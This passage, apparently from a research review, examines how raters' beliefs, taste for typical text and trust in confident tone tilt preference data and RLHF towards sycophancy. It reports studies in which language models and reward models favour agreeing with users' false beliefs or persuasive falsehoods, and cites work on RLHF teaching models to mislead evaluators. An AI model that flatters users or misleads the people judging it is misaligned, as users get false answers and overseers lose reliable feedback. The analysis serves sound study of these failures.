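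The last row represents a topic on which misconceptions are common. A rater may be right about 90% of everything she reads and still be wrong about most questions on such a topic. She can't tell this from her general record, because a false belief feels the same as a true one. If she thinks the two cake pans are the same size, she will reject the correct answer by following a sensible rule about surprising claims.

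Abendroth and Richter's design makes the rule look worse than it would in everyday life, because half the claims on each side were true and a person's position was therefore no guide to accuracy. Participants weren't told this, but their beliefs still made their judgments only slightly less accurate. On the issues where they took a side in experiment 1, they judged about 63% of claims correctly. The signal detection model implies that they would have reached about 64% with a neutral criterion for both sides. For an individual deciding what to believe, one percentage point is a small loss for a habit that may help elsewhere.

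The influence of prior beliefs is more serious when the judgments become training data. Combining labels from many raters can cancel out their individual mistakes, but not a misconception they share. And if a rater rejects whatever contradicts her beliefs, her labels give the developer information about those beliefs rather than about the answers.

A reasonable rater would also consider who is speaking. Readers seem to do this to some extent, as *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information* found in two experiments with short stories. But someone who votes between two unnamed models on LMArena doesn't know either model's record. Unless she looks the matter up, she has little to weigh against her own belief except how convincing each answer sounds.

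## Whether chosen answers agree with the user in preference datasets

Abendroth and Richter's participants judged one claim at a time, but the judgments that train assistants are mostly choices between whole answers. Some companies have published large collections of these choices. If raters favour whatever fits a belief, the chosen answers should agree with someone's views more often than the rejected ones do. Agreement with the user is the easiest to check, because the record contains the user's words.

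The best-known evidence that chosen answers tend to agree with the user comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. A crowdworker had marked one answer in each pair as more helpful. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was funnier and which agreed better with the human's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". GPT-4 could also rate the two answers as equal.

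They then used logistic regression to predict the crowdworkers' choices from the features:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is +1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are even, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the difference in scores calculated from named features. The researchers used Bayesian regression, initially treating every weight as probably close to zero and then updating the weights from the data. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on held-out pairs, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters, so the features capture much of what such a model can learn from these data.

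No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer that had more of one feature and equaled its rival on all the others would win at most about 56% of the time. Matching the user's views was among the strongest features. It stayed near the top when the researchers removed parts of the data or left out other features, although an authoritative tone sometimes ranked higher. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win.

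When the user is mistaken, agreement and truthfulness conflict. Suppose agreement is worth 6 points and truthfulness 4 (the 4 is invented), which correspond to weights of about 0.24 and 0.16. If a user wrongly writes that the two cake pans are the same size, an answer that agrees gains 0.24 and loses 0.16. The net gain of 0.08 gives that answer a 52% chance of beating the correction. If the two values were reversed, the correction would have the 52% chance.

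The regression gives each feature one weight for all 15,000 pairs, so it can't show whether raters value agreement as much when the user is wrong as when she is right. The question GPT-4 answered about agreement covered preferences as well as beliefs, so a meatless recipe for a vegetarian would count as agreement, though it isn't sycophantic.

### Convincing falsehoods against corrections

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people would choose a falsehood over its correction. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun is yellow when viewed from space, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each false answer, they told a language model to defend the misconception persuasively and kept the one of 4,096 attempts that a reward model scored highest. The true answers explained why the user was wrong. Five crowdworkers, who could not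 look anything up, chose between the two answers for each misconception, which gave 1,330 choices in all.

The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers also tested the reward model that helped train Claude 2, and it scored the false answer above the full correction for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. It scored the false answer above a bare reply such as "I don't think that's right" 95% of the time. The 95% figure is weak evidence about truth, since it compares a polished paragraph with a one-line dismissal.

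Sharma and colleagues measured each misconception's difficulty by asking Claude 2 how likely it was to be true, and used the answer as a stand-in for how likely a person was to believe it. If the stand-in is good, crowdworkers chose falsehoods more often when they were more likely to believe them already, which is what self-agreement predicts. But a crowdworker with no opinion about the colour of the sun could also have found a well-written falsehood convincing. The stand-in is also rough, because Claude 2 gave about three quarters of the misconceptions less than a 1% chance of being true, so most of the eight difficulty levels differ very little.

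### Warranted and unwarranted agreement

An assistant should agree with a user who is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in three datasets. These were HH-RLHF again, Chatbot Arena (votes from the site now called LMArena), and Community Alignment (choices among four answers by annotators in five countries). The researchers took up to 50,000 examples from each and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, about 42,000 in total.

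They used Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash Preview as a grader. It gives each of the user's claims one of seven labels, including valid, invalid, contested and unverifiable. It then rates each answer from 0 (a strong challenge to the user) to 6 (an explicit endorsement). An answer is flagged for inappropriate agreement if it doesn't challenge a claim that needs correction.

The main result is the percentage of comparisons in which the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

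| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The two answers were often equally agreeable, from 40% of comparisons in HH-RLHF to 70% in Community Alignment. Excluding these ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Both papers analysed HH-RLHF, and the 59% there is close to the 56% implied by Sharma and colleagues' largest effects, although the 56% assumes the other features are equal. The papers disagree more about what this preference means than about its size.

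Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that much of the preference appears where agreement is appropriate. Raters who reward an answer for confirming a true claim are rewarding accuracy, and an analysis that counts all agreement together can mistake this for a taste for flattery. In HH-RLHF, the gap on moral and interpersonal questions shrinks from 14.7 points when the claim is contested to 3.4 when it is invalid, as it should if raters notice the problem. (Sharma and colleagues' regression did include truthfulness as a separate feature, which should have removed some of this confusion.)

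This narrows the earlier claim but doesn't refute it. In Chatbot Arena, the gap on moral and interpersonal questions is larger for invalid claims than for contested ones. The problem also appears in Community Alignment, where the gap for invalid factual claims was +10.1 points among annotators in the United States, though that figure comes from only about 125 choices. A reward model trained on many cases of warranted agreement could also learn to score agreement highly even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise that possibility but didn't train a model on these labels to test it.

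The +23.4 needs some care to interpret because the grader labelled each example by its worst claim, and one example could count under several kinds of content. A conversation in the "invalid, moral" group might therefore contain a reasonable moral view and a false statement about something else.

The grader did well at flagging inappropriate agreement. Three of the researchers labelled 299 answers and discussed their disagreements, and the grader matched the majority on 275. In all 24 mismatches, it had flagged an answer that the majority thought acceptable. It also matched 92 of 99 further examples that experts had labelled by consensus. But these checks didn't test whether the grader could tell which of two answers was more agreeable, which is what the gaps in the table depend on. When the researchers used two other language models as graders, any two of the three agreed on only 54% to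 61% of pairs of answers. All three still found a positive overall gap in every dataset. Random grading mistakes pull the gap towards zero, so the real preference for agreeable answers may be somewhat stronger than the table shows.

### Mistakes that agree and mistakes that contradict

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted the opposite mistake, strongly challenging a valid claim. This count helps distinguish surprise from wrongness. A rater who reacts to wrongness should reject both an answer that endorses a false claim and one that disputes a true claim, whereas a rater who reacts to contradiction of the user will reject only the second.

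Their percentages imply the rates below. Each covers only the pairs in which one answer made the mistake and the other did not.

| Dataset | Raters chose the answer that wrongly agreed | Raters chose the answer that wrongly challenged |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 39% |

In all three datasets, raters were worse at rejecting mistaken agreement with the user than mistaken challenges. Voters in Chatbot Arena rejected mistaken challenges about three times in four, but chose mistaken agreement slightly more than half the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the preference for inappropriate agreement as slight. It is slight as a share of all comparisons, at 2.3 points or less, partly because in 80% to 87% of comparisons either both answers were flagged for inappropriate agreement or neither was, so raters could not reject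 one answer on that basis.

Several things besides a preference for agreement could contribute to the difference. The grader flags agreement too often, so some of the answers in the first column were probably fine and deserved to win. A strong challenge to a valid claim may also be rude, which gives raters another reason to reject it. Raters can also more easily notice when an answer disputes a well-known fact than when it accepts an obscure falsehood. Even so, raters who reliably rewarded truth would have chosen mistaken agreement well under half the time.

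Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern using a measure that doesn't depend on facts. They studied social sycophancy, which is excessive protection of the user's self-image, for example by validating the user's feelings or avoiding direct advice. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Cheng's team found it slightly more often in preferred than in rejected answers across four datasets. This extends the evidence to personal advice, but it doesn't show how much of the validation was unwarranted, since a person with a genuine grievance may deserve sympathy.

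### Agreement before preference training

Even if the labels clearly favor agreement with the user, this might explain only a small part of how assistants behave. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three families of small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Before preference training, developers usually use supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to imitate example answers. The researchers compared the models before and after preference training on three tests. In one, they counted how often a model gave up a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when a user objected. In the other two, they measured agreement with users' opinions and social sycophancy.

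By the end of supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four others. The largest rise was 7.2 points, in Tülu 3's agreement with users' opinions. Sharma and colleagues had also noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning.

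Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main source of sycophancy. The evidence is good for these three families but weaker for human raters, because developers can use AI-generated labels at this stage and different human labels might have had a different effect. People's reactions can also influence a model earlier, when developers decide which example answers are good enough for it to imitate. But an assistant's sycophancy alone does not show that its raters rewarded agreement.

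### The user's belief and the rater's belief

All the gaps above measure agreement with the user, but the surprise account predicts that raters prefer answers that match what they themselves expect. Abendroth and Richter could test this because they first asked participants for their positions. The preference analyses use only the user's words, the answers and the rater's choice, so they can't test it in the same way.

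A simple model shows how much this hides. Suppose that one answer agrees with the user and the other contradicts her. A share $s$ of raters hold the user's view and the rest hold the opposite one. Each rater chooses the answer that matches her own belief with probability $k$, so $k$ measures self-agreement. The answer that agrees with the user then wins with probability

$$P = sk + (1-s)(1-k)$$

| Raters who share the user's view (s) | Chance a rater chooses her own view (k) | Agreeing answer wins |
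|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 59% | 100% | 59% |
| 80% | 65% | 59% |
| 30% | 80% | 38% |

If answers that agree with the user win 59% of the time, as in HH-RLHF, the raters could be always following their own beliefs and sharing the user's view slightly more often than not. They could also usually share the user's view and follow their own beliefs only moderately. Raters who ignore their own beliefs and try to please the user could produce the same rate, and only they would respond to an instruction to stop pleasing the user. When half the raters share the user's view, the agreeing answer wins half the time however strongly raters favor their own beliefs, so a 50% win rate doesn't prove that they are impartial.

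How closely the user's view matches the rater's depends on how a dataset was made. In HH-RLHF, according to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. A crowdworker in that role has to imagine what a user would find helpful, so she may reward agreement with a view she doesn't hold. Even if she wrote the question, she may have been writing as an invented person. A preference for agreement in this dataset could therefore reflect crowdworkers' ideas of what users want as much as their own beliefs.

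Sharma and colleagues' misconception test avoided this difficulty by asking crowdworkers, who were not the users, only which answer was better. However, it didn't record what the crowdworkers believed.

Community Alignment draws on people in several countries to capture diverse values, so its annotators will include people on both sides of many views that users express, especially about morality. When they judge a view that isn't their own, $s$ could be near one half, and even strong self-agreement could then produce the overall gap of only 1.5 points. The gap may also be small because, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest, annotators on a project about values judge answers more carefully than someone voting for a favourite.

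Chatbot Arena comes closest to measuring self-agreement, because the voter is also the user. If voters believe what they write, $s$ is 100% and $P$ equals $k$. The agreeing answer won about 59% of untied comparisons, so self-agreement would be about 59%, where 50% means no preference for agreement. It would be about 55% when the agreement was mistaken. Both figures show a much weaker preference than the cake-pan vote might suggest, though grading mistakes probably lower the first figure. Cheng and colleagues also studied people judging answers that confirmed their own views, and found that people seeking advice about their own relationships can prefer and trust sycophantic answers.

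Some visitors to the site surely type claims they don't believe, to test whether a model will correct them. These visitors should prefer the answer that does, which would make users' preference for agreement with their own beliefs look weaker than it is. The two answers also usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may be chosen for its style or length.

The strength of the voter's belief also seems to matter. The grader recorded how open each user seemed to correction, from those who treated the matter as settled to those who asked for criticism. In Chatbot Arena, when the user's claims were valid, the gap was 21.8 points for the least open users and 13.4 for the most open. When a claim was invalid and the user was open to correction, the gap was −3.5, so these voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Openness partly reflects manners, and a polite person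 can hold a false belief firmly. But if it also reflects confidence, the result fits the prediction from predictive processing that people resist correction most when their prior belief is strong.

In the two datasets with large gaps, the gap changed in opposite directions when stakes were high, meaning that agreeing with a mistaken user could do serious harm. It was larger in high-stakes conversations than in low-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena (16.3 points versus 7.8) and smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9 versus 12.5). One possible reason is that the crowdworkers playing users in HH-RLHF become more cautious when bad advice could hurt someone, while the real users in Chatbot Arena have more invested in being right when their problem is serious. The contrast could also come from differences in the conversations each dataset contains.

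## Raters' preference for familiar and confident answers

Preference datasets don't record what raters expected, but an answer's probability under a base model, which has learned only to predict text, is a rough substitute. If raters reward low surprise for its own sake, they should tend to prefer the more probable of two equally good answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction and called the preference "typicality bias".

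### Typical text among equally correct answers

Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings of each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating. For each answer, they computed the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) under two base models. They then fitted the Bradley-Terry model to see whether the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. If typicality made no difference, its weight, α, would be zero.

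| Pairs compared | α using Llama 3.1 405B | α using GLM 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6,874 pairs with equal correctness ratings | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| All 28,283 pairs, adjusted for correctness | 0.46 | 0.49 |

All four estimates are well above zero. If one answer in a matched pair were one standard deviation more typical than the other, raters would choose it about 59% of the time.

The researchers also looked at 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets, using five smaller base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 52% to 62% of pairs. These pairs were not matched for correctness, so some of the preference may be for correct answers. UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets, contains GPT-4's judgments instead of people's, and its rates of 58% to 60% were no lower than most of the others. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also found that language models acting as judges favour text that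 is predictable to them. A preference for typical text is therefore not good evidence that human raters feel surprise. GPT-4 may have picked up the preference from human feedback, or typical answers may often be better.

There is some reason to think familiar answers are better. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that text sampled to be improbable is often defective, and two answers with the same correctness rating can differ in coherence. Zhang and colleagues' analysis also had no term for length. A longer answer gives the base model more context for predicting each new token, and raters tend to like longer answers up to a point. Some of α may therefore reflect a preference for coherence or length.

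### How a taste for typical text narrows a model's answers

Zhang and colleagues model the reward for an answer $y$ as its true quality $q$ plus a bonus for typicality:

$$r(y) = q(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the answer's probability under the base model. When training maximizes reward while penalizing drift from the base model, the best solution multiplies each answer's base probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The typicality bonus contributes a factor of $e^{\alpha\beta \log \pi_{\text{base}}}$, which is the base probability raised to the power αβ. The trained model is therefore

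$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{1+\alpha\beta}\, e^{\beta q(y)}$$

(Like Lambert, Zhang and colleagues use β for the restraint, so their exponent is 1 + α/β.)

Suppose that a base model gives one answer 60% of the time and an equally good answer 40% of the time. With α = 0.5 and β = 2, the exponent is 2. The quality terms cancel, and the squares of 0.6 and 0.4 are 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 69% and 31%. A harder push widens the gap:

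| Optimization strength, β | Exponent, 1 + αβ | Share of the more typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 2 | 69% |
| 6 | 4 | 84% |
| 10 | 6 | 92% |

If this continues, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, which researchers call mode collapse. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee makes the same pun about getting "mugged" each time.

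The example shows the direction of the effect but not its practical size. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the researchers estimated α from the average per token. For two answers of 100 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals only 0.0057 on the total. With β = 2, a 60–40 split would hardly change, and β would have to be about 175 to produce 69–31. Repetitive output can also have other causes. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning, which uses no preference labels, can leave a model's answers either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

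### Familiar wording and familiar claims

An answer can be typical because of how it is written or because of what it claims. "The two pans are the same size" is a more typical sentence than "The two pans exhibit dimensional parity", but both make the same false claim. "The two pans are different sizes" is as plainly worded as the first sentence and makes the opposite claim. The probability a base model assigns to an answer depends on both wording and content, but only a preference for familiar content would push an assistant towards what raters believe.

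Zhang and colleagues also combine them in their explanation. They cite research showing that people like text that is easy to process, and research suggesting that people examine information less critically when it fits what they already think.

Their method, however, probably removes much of the effect of belief. A rater who thinks the pans are the same size would presumably give the accurate answer a low correctness rating. That pair would then drop out of the matched comparison, and in the larger analysis the correctness term would account for most of the difference. The remaining preference is between answers that people considered about equally correct, so it is fairly good evidence that raters like typical text but weak evidence that they reward familiar beliefs. To find an effect of belief, researchers would need to check whether familiar falsehoods get higher correctness ratings than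 they deserve.

If raters do reward familiar claims, training can make a correction less common even when it is the better answer. Suppose the 60% answer is a misconception and the 40% answer corrects it. With α = 0.5, the formula implies that training raises the correction's share only if its advantage in quality is greater than 0.5 × ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.2. At that advantage, raters who judged on quality alone would choose the correction 55% of the time. If the advantage were only 0.1, training with β = 2 would reduce the correction's share from 40% to 35%.

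### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, compared raters' judgments of correctness with a more careful check, although they varied the answers' tone and not their familiarity. They gave five language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

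| Tone requested | Answers in which crowdworkers found factual errors | Answers in which the researchers found factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained factual errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, yet crowdworkers found errors in them less than a third as often. Crowdworkers missed errors even though they had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. A separate group's ratings of overall quality also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). The researchers knew what they were testing when they did their own checks, and they acknowledge that their ratings aren't strictly unbiased.

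Crowdworkers may trust a confident answer for reasons other than low surprise. People who sound unsure often know less, so it is sensible to doubt a hedged answer. In this experiment the hedges were misleading, partly because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Hosking and colleagues didn't measure what the crowdworkers expected to be true, so the experiment shows that tone can hide errors from raters, but not that the errors matched their beliefs.

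Another result from Hosking and colleagues is closer to a confusion between surprise and wrongness. As an attention check, they sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as less relevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. An answer to a different prompt is unexpected, but there is no reason for it to be less accurate. Hosking and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers formed a poor first impression that influenced all their other judgments, which explains the result as well as surprise does.

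A newer experiment suggests that hedging can make people's judgments more accurate. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people read exchanges about a puzzle in which a "Worker" placed pieces according to a "Helper's" instructions, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the Worker was to have placed a piece correctly. The average rating was 77.6 when the Worker's messages were generic and 56.1 when they were hedged. Only 36% of placements in these puzzles were correct, so hedging reduced people's overconfidence. It also helped them distinguish correct placements from incorrect ones. More detailed messages lowered the average to 67.3 while sounding just as confident, so people were responding to information as well as tone.

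Reward models also penalize hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a bias against uncertain language in human preference data, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) found the same bias in every reward model it tested. The models scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they began with an expression of uncertainty. When the correct answer was the hedged one, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. So a correction that begins "I'm not certain, but" would be at a disadvantage against a confident misconception, even if the rater had no opinion about the pans.

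### Swapped answers that raters accepted

If people noticed every violated expectation, a rater would object when an answer she had just rejected was presented as the one she chose. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* using choice blindness, a method psychologists first used with photographs of faces. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After some choices, a new page showed the chosen answer and asked the participant to justify choosing it. On four trials per person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that said the participant had selected it.

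Participants pointed out the swap in only 9% of the 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 participants never did. One had chosen an answer that referred to the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that raters object to any mismatch. Participants had every reason to expect their own choice on the next page, yet in most trials they justified a different one. But the mismatch was with their memory of a recent choice, not with a belief about the world. Many of their preferences were probably weak, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. Someone who can't remember which of two similar paragraphs she preferred may still object immediately to a claim that contradicts a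 firm belief.

The low detection rate also excludes some people who noticed something. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said the answer was not the one they had selected. By a broader measure, 40% of participants showed some awareness, and nine people who never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that people detect changes they don't report. The researchers measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise and arousal, while secretly swapping the pictures they had chosen. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs and reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later revealed the trick, participants correctly identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't reported. Their pupils had also widened during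 unreported swaps. Some participants said they had assumed they pressed the wrong key, and others thought the swaps were part of the experiment. In a second experiment with black-and-white faces, 23 people later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported, but their pupils again widened.

Pictures are easier to recognize than paragraphs, so Wu's participants may have missed more. But the pupil results suggest that a mismatch can produce a bodily response without the person objecting. A simple alarm account might therefore correctly describe people's first reaction but not their feedback, which contains only what they report.

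Raters can also notice something odd and still choose the answer that contains it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people compare pairs of answers whose text stayed blurred until they moved the mouse over it. One prompt asked for interesting flavourings for beef patties. A participant lingered over a statement that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is "it's used as a weapon", then chose the answer that included it. This is only one example, and the time a mouse spends on a phrase doesn't show what the reader thought of it.

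Participants returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials and to the one they rejected in 25%. They also skipped more of the rejected answer, especially towards its end. Raters who often make up their minds partway through will miss some errors because they never read them.

### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Wu made the swaps after raters had chosen, so the 91% that passed without comment is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong. To test the effect of unreliable labels, Wu trained separate reward models on HH-RLHF with some preferences randomly reversed. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average difference between the scores of chosen and rejected answers for a small model, while a larger model required 33% for the same drop.

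The usual test, how often the reward model agrees with human choices on new pairs, barely detected the problem. With 10% of labels reversed, the small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With half reversed, using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers was no better than picking at random, even though the winners' scores kept rising with the number of candidates. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing them on the 30% with the clearest differences left it largely intact.

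Random reversals are a poor model of shared beliefs. A shared misconception can turn the majority against the correct answer, whereas random reversals only weaken a majority preference unless more than half the labels are reversed. If 73% of raters choose the correct answer about the pans and 16% of the labels are then reversed at random, the correct answer is still preferred in about 66% of comparisons. Wu's reward models similarly became less confident overall but did not make more confident mistakes.

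## How a tilt in the labels becomes a change in the model

A misconception that many raters share can make a reward model score the wrong answer higher, and training then pushes the assistant towards that answer. Shapira and colleagues work out the direction and strength of this push mathematically.

Suppose a user writes that the two cake pans are the same size, and the assistant can either agree or correct her. In the pool of raters, 60% share her misconception and choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time. The other 40% know better but still choose it 30% of the time, perhaps because it is friendlier or because they are skimming. (These numbers are invented.) The agreeing answer then wins

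$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.60$$

of comparisons. A Bradley-Terry reward model that fits these choices perfectly must score the agreeing answer higher by

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} \approx 0.41$$

This is the reward gap, the average score a reward model gives to answers that endorse a user's false belief minus the average score it gives to answers that correct that belief. Here there is only one answer of each kind, so the gap is the difference between their scores.

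If only 20% of the raters share the misconception and each group behaves as before, the agreeing answer wins 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40% of comparisons, and the gap becomes −0.41. The gap is zero when 40% of raters share the misconception. This is below one half because the agreeing answer also wins some votes from raters who know better.

### From the reward gap to the assistant's answers

As in the mode-collapse example, the ideal solution for the last stage of RLHF reweights the answers the model already gives:

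$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

$r(y)$ is the answer's score, and $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base model's answers. Dividing by $Z$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The base model in this formula is the one that enters this stage, so it can already hold a conversation.

Let $A$ be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The trained model's rate of agreement is the base model's average of $A e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the base model's own rate gives Shapira and colleagues' main result:

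$$E_{\pi_\beta}[A] - E_{\text{base}}[A] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(A,\ e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

Because $Z$ is always positive, training raises agreement with a false belief exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that agreement and exponentiated reward tend to be high together among the base model's answers. If β is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the condition reduces to a positive reward gap. The same formula applies to length, flattery or any other feature of an answer.

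With two answers, the effect is easy to calculate. Let $p$ be the base model's chance of agreeing, and let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the scores of the agreeing answer and the correction. Reweighting gives the agreeing answer a weight of $p e^{\beta r_1}$ and the correction a weight of $(1-p) e^{\beta r_0}$. The odds of agreement after training are the ratio of the two:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times e^{\beta\Delta}$$

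A model that agrees 30% of the time has odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If 60% of raters share the misconception, $e^{\Delta}$ is 1.5, so training at β = 1 raises the odds to 0.64, a 39% chance of agreeing. Training at β = 5 multiplies the original odds by $1.5^5$, about 7.6, which raises the chance to 76%.

| Raters who share the misconception | Agreeing answer wins | Reward gap | Agreement at β = 1 | Agreement at β = 5 |
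|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | +0.41 | 39% | 77% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 40% | −0.41 | 22% | 5% |

The raters in the first row were split 60–40, but strong enough optimization would make the assistant agree almost every time. RLHF in this form can turn a modest majority on either side into near-unanimity, so it doesn't reproduce the raters' division of opinion.

The effect also depends on how often the base model agreed to begin with. If it agreed only 1% of the time, the same positive gap would raise this to 1.5% at β = 1 and 7% at β = 5, so at the higher β the model would make the mistake seven times as often. Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect nearly vanishes when a model is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user says, but in this example that holds only at the lower β.

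The ideal solution only reweights existing answers, so it can't explain where a completely new habit comes from. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which, before post-training, models rarely gave up a correct answer when challenged without an argument, but did so afterwards. Imitating example answers could introduce such a habit, which preference training might then strengthen or weaken.

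### When raters' majority preference doesn't decide the outcome

A real model can agree or disagree in many ways, and some of its answers will be much better than others. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one affect the reward gap. If people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the gap is the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins, taken over all such pairs.

Averaging log-odds differs from counting wins because a lopsided loss counts for more than a narrow win. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so crude that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer the agreeing answer in 54% of comparisons. But the log-odds are +0.41 for the better answers and −4.60 for the crude ones, so the weighted average is −0.09, and the reward model scores agreeing answers lower than corrections on average.

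A very weak push would therefore reduce agreement slightly. A stronger one would increase it, from 30% to 37% at β = 1, because training almost eliminates the crude answers and leaves the more persuasive ones. The average gap reliably predicts the direction of the change only when the push is weak, because the highest-scoring answers matter more as β grows.

Shapira and colleagues give an example in which this works in favour of the truth. Every agreeing answer scores 1. Most corrections score 0, but a few score much higher, as a correction might if it set out the areas of the two pans clearly. If 10% of corrections score 3, agreeing answers have the higher average score and win about 67% of comparisons. A model that starts at 30% agreement then changes as follows:

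| Optimization strength, β | Agreement after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 7% |

The weak push favours the kind of answer raters usually prefer, while the strong push favours the few excellent corrections. The result is more worrying when the two kinds of answer are swapped. Raters then prefer the correction 67% of the time, but 10% of the agreeing answers are exceptionally convincing, and training at β = 2 raises agreement from 30% to 71%. Sharma and colleagues' false answers were of this exceptionally convincing kind, each the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Whether ordinary RLHF makes falsehoods more convincing to people is disputed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that it raised evaluators' error rates. However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*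 (ICLR Blogposts) identified serious faults in the training setup and didn't reproduce the misleading behaviour in the one experiment it corrected.

These examples also assume that the Bradley-Terry model can fit people's choices, but it generally won't exactly fit the pooled choices of raters with different beliefs. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, while the best-fitting reward model favours correction by 0.07. They also prove that a large enough tilt in the choices can't be reversed this way. If all the relevant probabilities lie between 20% and 80% and the fitted ones are off by 2 percentage points on average, any tilt above 0.125 guarantees a positive reward gap, and the tilt in the pan example is 0.41.

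### When the user is also the rater

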